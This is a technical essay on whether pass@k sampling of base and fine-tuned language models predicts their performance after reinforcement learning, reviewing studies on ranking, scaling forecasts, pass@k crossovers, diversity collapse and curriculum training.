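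The results also provide little evidence about the strong preview claim. A straight line can predict final pass@1 well from pass@64 even if final pass@1 is always far lower. So a developer who wants a score and not just a ranking must first train a few versions to calibrate the line, which a forecaster with no trained versions can't do. For Llama, three versions were enough for an average R² of 0.80 or more.

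### Where the ranking failed

Pass@k may rank models well only if they have had the same kind of fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues varied only the data and the amount of training, whereas *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared different fine-tuning methods. In that comparison, ranking the models by pass@1 or by pass@k at large k did not always match their ranking after reinforcement learning. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the method that scored best before reinforcement learning produced the worst model after it.

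A run can also fail for technical reasons. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) used pass@k and answer length to decide when to stop fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model, and chose the version trained on the data 8 times. The version trained on it 16 times had a higher pass@1 but failed in reinforcement learning. The training and sampling software gave different probabilities for that version's answers, and the difference was about five times as large as for the chosen version. Choosing by pass@k helped here, but a problem of this kind could ruin the training of a model with excellent pass@k.

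Whether pass@1 or pass@k better predicts the result of reinforcement learning can also depend on how long the training lasts. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that among versions of a robot-control model with similar pass@1, those with higher pass@k at large k did better after reinforcement learning. When pass@1 differed a lot, pass@k did not rank the versions reliably. On some tasks, a much earlier version with lower pass@1 but higher pass@k overtook the later one, but only after a large amount of reinforcement learning.

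### When pass@k is a ceiling

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues studied how the starting model affects what reinforcement learning achieves (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026). They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, many of them mathematical, and saved copies of the model (checkpoints) along the way. From each checkpoint, they trained one model by reinforcement learning alone, one by fine-tuning on a worked solution to each problem, and one by fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

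Reinforcement learning on a checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pretraining raised its pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 percent. On both GSM8K and MATH, checkpoints with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards, so Bansal and colleagues suggest pass@k as a low-compute test of whether reinforcement learning will work. This evidence is weaker than the rank correlations of Kang and colleagues, because models improve on most measures during pretraining and pass@1 might have predicted the results just as well.

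More importantly, Bansal and colleagues found that the effect of reinforcement learning on GSM8K pass@32 depended on whether they had fine-tuned the checkpoint first. Without fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Fine-tuning raised pass@32 a lot, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly while still raising pass@1. They suspect that the model had already seen solutions to the same problems during fine-tuning, so it had little left to discover during reinforcement learning.

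Whether pass@k looks like a ceiling therefore depends on when someone measures it. From about 10 billion tokens onwards, the two routes reached similar pass@32. Both ended above the base model's pass@32, so a forecaster who used that as an upper limit would have been wrong about both. Pass@32 measured after fine-tuning would have been a correct upper limit for reinforcement learning. Outsiders can usually sample only the released version of a commercial model, and they don't know which of its training stages the developer will repeat or replace.

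Chance also affected the results. At 4 billion tokens, Bansal and colleagues compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and differed only in their random seed. Rewards during training were nearly identical, but one model improved greatly on GSM8K, while the other barely improved in pass@1 and got worse in pass@32. No measurement of the checkpoint could have predicted which outcome would occur. The main results show the successful runs, so they overstate what a developer could count on at 4 billion tokens, though the problem had disappeared by 10 billion.

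The experiments also bear on whether small groups of attempts miss rare successes. Bansal and colleagues trained their model on problems it had solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts, using groups of either 5 or 64 attempts. The final scores were similar. With the larger groups, the model learned more from each problem but used more computation. The test did not isolate problems with success rates far below 1 percent, where small groups should be most likely to miss successes.

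### A task built to separate the causes

A synthetic task lets researchers control exactly what a model knows before reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying the first to 48213 gives 82134, and applying the second to that gives 12134. Each problem combined two to four operations, including both kinds. A program checked every intermediate string, so a model could not succeed by guessing the final one.

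Qu taught three small models either the first of two operations or both, then showed some of them 100 or 300 examples of combined operations. Each version received the same reinforcement learning, repeated with three random seeds. The table gives pass@64 before reinforcement learning and average pass@1 after it, measured on 150 new problems.

| Taught beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
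|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| First operation, 100 combinations | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| First operation, 300 combinations | 3.3 → 17.2% | 2.0 → 23.4% | 9.3 → 39.9% |
| Both operations | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0% |
| Both operations, 100 combinations | 18.0 → 45.2% | 63.3 → 97.9% | 7.3 → 31.1% |
| Both operations, 300 combinations | 89.3 → 98.8% | 98.7 → 98.9% | 53.3 → 86.8% |

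In all nine cases with at least one success before training, pass@1 after training exceeded pass@64 before it. Pass@64 was therefore too low as a prediction, whereas in Singh and colleagues' experiments on MATH it would have been much too high. The results probably differ because one procedure solves every problem in Qu's task, as in addition, so learning carries over more easily than in competition mathematics.

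Eight of the nine versions with no earlier successes stayed at zero. The exception was the Gemma model that had learned both operations, which went from zero to 47.6 percent. Qu went back to its training data and found that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it could solve the same share of test problems, it would still solve none in a 150-problem test about 64 percent of the time (0.997^150). A few hundred more test problems might have revealed some successes before training.

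The versions taught both operations performed each one almost perfectly when asked for it alone, but none solved a single combined problem before reinforcement learning. Burnham models a solution as a chain of steps, which implies that near-perfect steps should give a near-perfect solution. These models apparently couldn't keep track of the sequence and move from one step to the next. Other versions saw 300 combinations but had no separate lessons in the second operation. They used it correctly in some solutions but almost always failed when asked for it alone. Testing the component skills separately was therefore a poor substitute for testing the whole task, and Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that testing them separately improves on pass@k.

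### Predicting which problems will improve

Predicting a model's average score is easier than predicting which problems it will learn to solve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) used several reinforcement learning runs from each of two base models to test how well the improvement on each problem in a new run could be predicted. The best signal from the base model correlated with the actual gains at 0.36 for one base model and 0.17 for the other. The gains of a single model from a different group of runs were a better predictor, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34.

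Part of that advantage was an artefact of comparing every trained model with the same base-model samples. If the base model was unlucky on a problem in those samples, every trained model appeared to gain on it, which made their gains look more alike. When the researchers used separate base-model samples for each comparison, the correlations for the other run fell to 0.37 and 0.28, and those for the best base-model signal were 0.28 and 0.16. Even at 0.28, the base-model signal accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in gains (0.28 squared). A developer can average out such prediction errors across a benchmark, but an evaluator can't do that when predicting whether a model will learn one particular dangerous task.

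### From small models to larger ones

The experiments so far trained the same model further. Researchers have also used rare successes to predict larger models before training them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt, which used HumanEval and smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI fitted the formula

−(average of log p) = α·C^(−k),

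where p is the success rate on a problem, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants (this k has nothing to do with the number of attempts). OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training had finished.

Averaging the logarithms of success rates gives rare successes much more weight than pass@1 does. Suppose a model solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 45.5 percent, but the average logarithm corresponds to a rate of 9.5 percent. If the harder problem's rate rises to 10 percent, pass@1 rises to 50 percent, and the rate from the average logarithm rises to 30 percent. The average logarithm therefore shows progress on hard problems early, but predicting it correctly isn't enough to determine pass@1.

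OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reported very accurate predictions for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate ones for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The method can't forecast performance on problems that the small models never solve, because it needs every small model to solve each included problem at least once. Some tasks also broke the trend. On Hindsight Neglect, for example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the decline.

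Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, published the details that OpenAI had not. They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, keeping the design and the mixture of training data the same within each series. They sampled each problem until the model had succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of around 100,000 attempts. If the second success came on attempt 5,000, they estimated the success rate as 2 in 5,000. This let them measure a success rate for small models that would score zero on an ordinary test.

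Their forecast started from the tokens in a correct answer. The chance of writing the answer is the product of the chances of its tokens, and a model's loss on each token tends to fall as a power of its size. Under some simplifying assumptions, the success rate is then

p = exp(−c·N^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. Hu and colleagues fitted this formula to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. They tried one curve for the whole benchmark and a separate curve for each problem, with the model's loss on the correct answer as a guide where successes were too rare.

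| Task (model series) | Actual rate | One curve | Error | Separate curves | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1) | 5.99% | 6.55% | +9% | 5.99% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval (2) | 4.28% | 5.19% | +21% | 4.40% | +3% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.346% | 0.377% | +9% | 0.352% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.261% | 0.238% | −9% | 0.311% | +19% |

The errors are relative to the actual rate. The paper's headline error of 0.05 percent is the best of the four results with separate curves, and the worst is 19 percent. The predictions are still good for success rates this low, but the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used to make them.

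The formula failed on five of eight other tasks, which asked models to follow unusual patterns from a few examples. Success on those five rose faster with model size than the formula allows. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded even in 100,000 attempts, so Hu and colleagues could not establish the shape of the curve. They proved that long chains of reasoning would not cause the acceleration under their formula. If every step improves as the formula predicts, the hardest steps increasingly limit success on the whole solution, and growth slows on the scale they used. They suggest instead that a model contains several ways of solving a task and that a better one takes over as the model grows. If so, a forecast based on the weaker method's early successes would be too low, but they describe their evidence for this explanation as superficial.

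*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later tested how accurate such forecasts remain as the gap in compute grows, by predicting the GSM8K results of the largest Pythia model from models trained with less compute. Predictions of pass@1 and pass@100 from compute became reliable only when those models included one with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. Predictions of pass@10,000 required one with about a thirtieth. Even then, the typical error for pass@1 and pass@100 was about 10 percent of the logarithm of the score, enough to turn a true score of 2 percent into a forecast of about 1.4 or 3 percent.

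The Pythia tests also offer an alternative to mass sampling, which is to measure the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution. This probability predicted success about as well as compute did, and the fitted relationship stayed stable even when the models used to fit it had about 100,000 times less compute than the target. A forecaster with reference solutions and access to a model's probabilities may be able to measure progress before any sampled attempt succeeds.

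These three studies used rare successes to measure the same quantity in several models, then extended the trend to a larger one, rather than reading one model's pass@100 as the next model's pass@1. This avoids having to choose a k, but it requires a series of comparable models. The developer of a commercial model may have such a series, but outsiders usually see only the final product.

### Why a new generation is harder

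All these experiments kept most of the training process fixed, comparing versions that shared a base model or a pretraining recipe on tasks with clear tests of success. Developers of a new model generation can change the data, architecture and training methods together, and some of these experiments show how much even one such change can matter.

Kang and colleagues gave Mistral and Qwen3 the same fine-tuning data and the same reinforcement learning. With more fine-tuning examples, Mistral's pass@1 rose both before and after reinforcement learning. Qwen3's pass@1 before reinforcement learning also rose substantially, but its pass@1 afterward stayed about the same regardless of how many examples were added. A line fitted to Mistral's results would therefore have wrongly predicted an improvement in Qwen3's pass@1 after reinforcement learning.

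Bansal and colleagues changed the pretraining instead. On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning alone did not match fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. A model four times as large started with higher scores but gained no more from training than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining produced a much larger gain. A forecaster could not have known from the old model's size or pass@k that the developer was about to add that text.

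## Why base models can overtake their trained versions at many attempts

A base model trained further with only reinforcement learning usually solves more problems in one attempt than it did before. With hundreds of attempts at each problem, though, the base model sometimes solves more than its trained version. This suggests that the training mostly increases how often the model produces solutions it could already produce. If so, the base model's pass@k would be an upper limit on the trained model's pass@1.

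*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gave an early sign of this effect. After reinforcement learning, its model did better under majority voting but no better at pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) noted that this result covered only one fine-tuned model and two benchmarks, and tested the effect much more widely.

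### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues mostly compared starting models with public versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They drew 128 attempts per problem on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others, including the 2024 AIME. They also tested programming and questions about images, where the starting models had already received some fine-tuning.

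The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a trained model that led by nearly 30 points with one attempt also fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

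Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The table shows the results in percent as GRPO training went on.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
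| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and barely reduced coverage. On Omni-MATH, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4. On MATH500, the base model's final lead of 0.8 points amounts to four problems.

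The paper's claim that base models consistently win at large k is therefore too strong. In a comparison of six training algorithms, which used the 150-step model for GRPO, all six trained models beat the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500. Three of them also beat it on Omni-MATH, by at most 0.6 points.

Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23. On about 50 programming problems, the trained model failed to solve 4 of the 23 that its starting model had solved, and solved only one that the starting model had not.

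Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, kept a model's pass@k curve clearly above the base model's. Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's solutions. In this case, DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from its much larger R1. Yue and colleagues suggest that the stronger model can supply ways of reasoning that the weaker one would not have found by sampling, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own attempts.

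### How solid the crossing is

Two curves can cross by chance, especially on a benchmark of 30 problems. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) sets a stricter test: the trained model must be significantly ahead at some number of attempts and significantly behind at some larger number, on the same problems. Of nine public models tested with the usual limits on answer length, only one passed, and it failed after a correction for the number of comparisons. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. The curves visibly crossed for all four, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but three failed the test even before the correction.

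A test that fails to detect a crossing doesn't show that there was none. For one of the nine models, Yang calculated that 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each gave only a 21 percent chance of detecting the estimated loss. Adding problems would raise that chance far more than adding attempts at each problem.

The limit on answer length can also determine whether the base model overtakes the trained one. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6 percent of the base model's answers but only 12.2 percent of the trained model's, and the two models' curves did not cross. They crossed visibly but not significantly at 16,000 tokens, and significantly at 32,000.

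Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, and the two with 7 billion parameters showed no significant loss. Training raised pass@1 by 4 to 11 points across the four models, but changed pass@128 by only −2.1 to +0.8 points. For previewing the next model, this small change in pass@k at large k matters more than whether the curves cross.

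Yang's results also supported the contrast with learning from examples. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in several ways and tested each version on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. Four versions trained by GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while ordinary fine-tuning on solutions kept the model ahead throughout.

### How training loses rare solutions

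Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to the model training on its own attempts. Its common solutions appear most often in training and collect most of the reward, so they take a larger share of the probability and rare solutions become even rarer.

Training reduces coverage when it makes a model rely almost entirely on an approach that works on most problems, even on problems where that approach gives the wrong answer. Losing one of several correct solutions to a problem doesn't by itself reduce coverage, because the others still count. On Minerva, Yue and colleagues found that after training, fewer problems had success rates around 10 or 20 percent, while more had rates near 100 percent and more had a rate of exactly zero.

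The formula for ideal training can't produce such losses, but Yang considers a version in which training also sharpens the model's whole distribution by raising the probability of each possible answer to a power and rescaling. Two problems with the same success rate before training can then have very different success rates afterward.

Suppose a model gives one correct solution to each of two problems 10 percent of the time. On the first problem, it also gives ninety different wrong solutions, each 1 percent of the time. On the second, it gives the same wrong solution the other 90 percent of the time. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the success rate on the first problem to 53 percent but cuts it to 1.2 percent on the second.

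Real models behave similarly. Yang found two AIME problems that a base model had solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

Training raised the success rate on most of the problems that the base model rarely solved. Among problems that the base model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts and the trained model could still solve, the median problem became two to seven times as likely to be solved, depending on the pair of models. Yang traces the entire loss at large k to 2 to 3 percent of the problems that the base model had solved. On each of these, the trained model settled on one wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. It failed on most of them even when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

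This may be why extra randomness doesn't restore the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was about as varied as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

According to Zhou, the damage occurs on what he calls boundary problems, which the base model solves in roughly 0.2 to 10 percent of attempts. In his simplified account, training makes the model always give the right solution if its initial success rate is above some threshold, and always give a wrong one if it is below. With a threshold of 5 percent, a model that initially solves a problem 2 percent of the time would almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts before training, but never after.

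Zhou tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH with GRPO three times. On average, the trained models led the base model at 64 attempts, 60.8 percent to 57.8 percent, and trailed it by 0.8 points at 256. On a separate set of 3,000 problems, he reports that coverage of the boundary problems fell by 39 points. That figure may be unreliable, because the paper counts 654 lost problems in the boundary group but only 201 among all problems, and both counts can't be right unless they cover different sets.

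Zhou's remedy first has the base model attempt each training problem eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, GRPO proceeds as usual. If all eight fail, the reward for that problem is dropped, and the model is only penalised for drifting from the base model's behaviour on it. This protected about 70 percent of the problems.

| Training method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
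| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with protected problems | 29.0% | 73.0% |
| GRPO with the same penalty on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| GRPO without the problems it would have protected | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| GRPO stopped after 300 of 1,000 steps | 25.0% | 70.2% |

The figures for GRPO with and without protection are averages of three runs, and the last three rows come from one run each. Stopping early gave the same pass@1 as the full run and kept pass@256 above the base model's. This result and Yue and colleagues' results by training step suggest that much of the loss comes from training for too long. The effect of a general penalty is less clear, since Yue and colleagues found that a weak one made pass@128 much worse.

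### Getting the gain without training

If reinforcement learning mostly reweights existing solutions, sampling the base model in a better way might achieve much of the same gain. Karan and Du tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think* (2025). They sampled from the *power distribution*, which is made by raising the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power and rescaling the results, as in the example above. The method needs no training, checker or reward.

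*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately, which is not equivalent to sharpening the probabilities of complete answers. Suppose a model takes opening A 60 percent of the time and then chooses evenly among six continuations. It takes opening B the other 40 percent of the time and always continues in the same way. Raising the probabilities of the openings to the fourth power and rescaling them increases A's share to 84 percent. Doing the same to the probabilities of complete answers gives B 98 percent, because B's single answer has a probability of 40 percent and each of A's six answers has only 10 percent.

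There are too many possible answers to calculate these shares exactly. Karan and Du instead had the model repeatedly rewrite parts of its answer, and they accepted or rejected each rewrite using a rule that makes the results approach the power distribution. With this method, the base model did as well in a single attempt as a version trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes better.

This procedure requires extra computation for every answer. According to *Power-SMC* (2026), the original version is too slow for practical use, but the paper presents one that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.

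The gain also depends on the model and the problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a test with Qwen3-4B-Base in which the method scored 10.0 percent on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8 percent, compared with 9.6 for ordinary sampling and 13.3 for always choosing the most probable token. Sharpening without a checker favours outputs to which the model already assigns high probability, so it helps only when those outputs tend to be right.

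In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for changes inside a model during training. They planted arithmetic mistakes in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 stages of training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed which answers the model gave but not how it represented reasoning errors.

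This evidence is very narrow. It covers one model with 1 billion parameters, one kind of mistake-detection task and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Its earliest measurements came after 200 training steps, so it includes no comparison with the model before reinforcement learning. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. That is a gain of three of the 128 problems tested, but it is the opposite of the loss that Yue and colleagues describe.

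### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The main objection to the finding that base models overtake their trained versions is that many of a base model's rare successes may be lucky guesses or come from faulty reasoning, which could considerably inflate its pass@1,024 on the AIME.

Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. On GSM8K problems with success rates below 5 percent, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved, and for 23 of the 25 that the trained model had solved. For the AIME, they removed problems that the base model occasionally answered correctly without reasoning, which left 18 of 30. The base model still overtook the trained model on these as the number of attempts grew. Among the hardest of the 18, the base model had a sound solution to 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model to 4 of 6.

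These checks show that not all of the base model's rare successes are guesses, but six AIME problems are too few to tell how many are. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a guess is unlikely to pass a full set of tests. But Yang found no significant crossing when testing two different models on two of the same programming benchmarks with an 8,000-token limit.

Wen, Liu and colleagues graded the reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

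The base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes passed it when only final answers were graded, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning was graded too, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on MATH500 and another competition set, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

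Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning, even though the reasoning itself is never checked. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time and faulty reasoning 20 percent, sound reasoning earns more reward on average, so training makes it more common. The argument fails on problems where a faulty shortcut is just as likely to reach the right answer, and they acknowledge that training could then reinforce the shortcut.

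Their comparison covers only one pair of models and relies on a judge that can make mistakes. If the judge accepted bad reasoning, that would tend to help the base model at large k. If it rejected terse but valid solutions, that might hurt the base model, provided the base model wrote more of them. The result is good evidence that guessing exaggerates the crossing on the AIME, but it doesn't explain Yang's locked problems, where the trained model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

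### A ceiling for pass@1

If reinforcement learning adds few new solutions, the trained model's pass@1 can't rise much above the base model's pass@k at large k, but it may stay far below it. Yue and colleagues calculate this gap to show how much training algorithms could still improve. A forecaster who used the base model's pass@256 to predict the trained model's pass@1 would be wrong by the same amount. Across the six algorithms in the study, the prediction would have been 41 to 45 points too high on the Omni-MATH test and 21 to 23 points too high on MATH500.

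The k that best predicted the trained model's single-attempt score was much smaller than 256 and differed between benchmarks. Zhou reports more points on the same base model's curve, and interpolating between them shows that the model's score with one attempt after GRPO matched its score with about 5 attempts before GRPO on Omni-MATH and about 10 on MATH500. A forecaster who applied k = 5 from Omni-MATH to MATH500 would have predicted about 64 percent, but the trained model scored 74 percent.

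Longer training didn't close the gap either, and it mostly improved the model's reliability on the problems it trained on. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent on the training problems, but only from 25.1 to 28.3 percent on the Omni-MATH test problems.

Pass@k is most useful as a ceiling when it is low. If a base model solves only 30 percent of a benchmark in 1,000 attempts, a forecaster who accepts this view would not expect reinforcement learning alone to bring pass@1 much above 30 percent. If the base model solves 90 percent, the ceiling rules out very little. The ceiling holds only while the developer keeps the same base model and the same kind of training. Distillation raised it in the experiments of Yue and colleagues, more pretraining can raise it, and some researchers report that reinforcement learning itself can exceed it.

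## Problems that become solvable only after reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning only changes how often a model gives solutions it could already give, problems the base model can never solve should stay unsolved after training. Several groups report problems that a base model failed on every attempt but solved after training. Whether these results disprove that view depends on how certain we can be that the base model's success rate was zero.

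### How much 256 failures can rule out

If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its success rate on that problem is below about 1.2 percent. If the true success rate is p, all 256 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^256, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1.16 percent. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to interpret problems that a model never solves. The table gives the upper limit on the success rate for other numbers of attempts. The last column shows the success rate on a problem exactly at that limit after ideal training that multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1,000.

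| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Rate after ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | almost 100% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 98% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 92% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 23% |

Reweighting alone could therefore take a model from no successes in 256 attempts at a problem to solving it nine times out of ten. The limit also holds only for a problem chosen beforehand. If a model had a 1.2 percent success rate on each of 100 problems, it would fail all 256 attempts on about five of them by chance, and those would be listed as unsolved.

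Chance can make an unchanged model look better. On a problem with a success rate of 0.5 percent, a model has a 28 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. In another 256 attempts, the same model has a 72 percent chance of at least one success. A researcher who tests a model before and after training will count some of these problems as newly solved even if the training did nothing.

### Gains hidden by larger losses

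Pass@k can fall over a whole benchmark even if training makes some new problems solvable, as long as more problems stop being solvable. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, counted the gained and lost problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 training problems of MATH for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and tested it on AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. Of the 976 test problems, the base model solved 711 at least once in 256 attempts and never solved the other 265.

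| Group of problems | Total | At least 2 successes in 256 | At least 5 successes in 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly solved after 2 epochs (of 265) | 70 | 27 | 3 |
| Newly solved after 20 epochs (of 265) | 38 | 17 | 3 |
| Lost after 20 epochs (of 711) | 152 | 91 | 32 |

The last two columns count the trained model's successes on the newly solved problems and the base model's successes on the lost ones. By the end, the model had gained 38 problems and lost 152, so its coverage fell by 11.7 points.

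Chen and colleagues also calculated how easily chance could produce such changes. If training didn't change a problem's success rate, each success was about equally likely to come before or after training. A single success would then have a 50 percent chance of coming after training, while five successes would all come after it only 3 percent of the time. By that standard, only 3 of the 38 problems gained by the end show a clear change, and a few of the 265 problems tested could meet it by chance.

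The base model solved roughly 38 more problems across the three benchmarks with 256 attempts than with 128, so another 256 attempts without further training might have solved about 30 more. The 38 gains after 20 epochs are close to that number and could be mostly luck. The 70 gains after 2 epochs are about twice as many. This is better evidence that early training made some very rare successes more common, but neither count shows that any problem had a success rate of zero before training.

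Of the 265 problems, the model solved 68 at two or more consecutive checkpoints. A single lucky attempt is an unlikely explanation for these, but a problem with an unchanged success rate of 0.5 percent would usually pass the same test. Repeated successes therefore show that the success rate is above zero but don't establish that training raised it.

### Training only on the failures

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to *overtraining*, which is continued training on problems where coverage has almost no room to improve. If a model succeeds once in a group of 8 attempts, its estimated success rate is 1 in 8, and its estimated pass@256 is almost exactly 100 percent. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and it still makes the model's answers less varied. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while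 pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

They therefore tried updating the model only on problems with no success in 8 attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

A model can learn from a group of attempts that all fail, although GRPO gets no signal from such a group because it subtracts the group's average reward. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, so training made those attempts less likely. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right answer 0.1 percent of the time. If training cuts the wrong answer to 20 percent and the other answers grow in proportion, the right answer doubles to 0.2 percent, even though the model has never sampled it.

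A base model that fails a problem in all 8 attempts may still be able to solve it. If it has a 99 percent chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it still has an 87 percent chance of failing all 8. Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning may therefore come from making the base model's rare solutions more frequent.

A full method built on this idea gives most weight to problems with no successes and skips those with four or more successes in eight attempts. It raised pass@1 on OlympiadBench from 28.5 to 37.1 percent and left pass@256 at 78.5 percent, the same as the base model's. Pass@256 rose by 0.2 points on Minerva and by 10 points, or three problems, on AIME 2025. Each method had only one training run. Apart from those three problems, the results show more clearly that the training avoids losing solutions than that it adds new ones.

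Zhou had also protected coverage, but with a nearly opposite rule that dropped the reward on problems the base model failed eight times. Both rules helped, so it isn't settled whether coverage can grow only through updates on failed problems.

### Help with the hardest problems

Cai and colleagues tried to make use of problems the model failed by combining a curriculum, or planned order of difficulty, with worked solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they sampled every training problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed to solve them once. They then fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 problems near or beyond its limit, and ran GRPO on a range of difficulties chosen to include enough problems that the model sometimes solved.

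The easier problems continue to provide some reward while the teacher's solutions help the model start solving harder ones. If those solutions raise the model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, the chance that a group of 8 attempts contains a success rises from 0.08 percent to 34 percent. GRPO can then reinforce the model's own successes.

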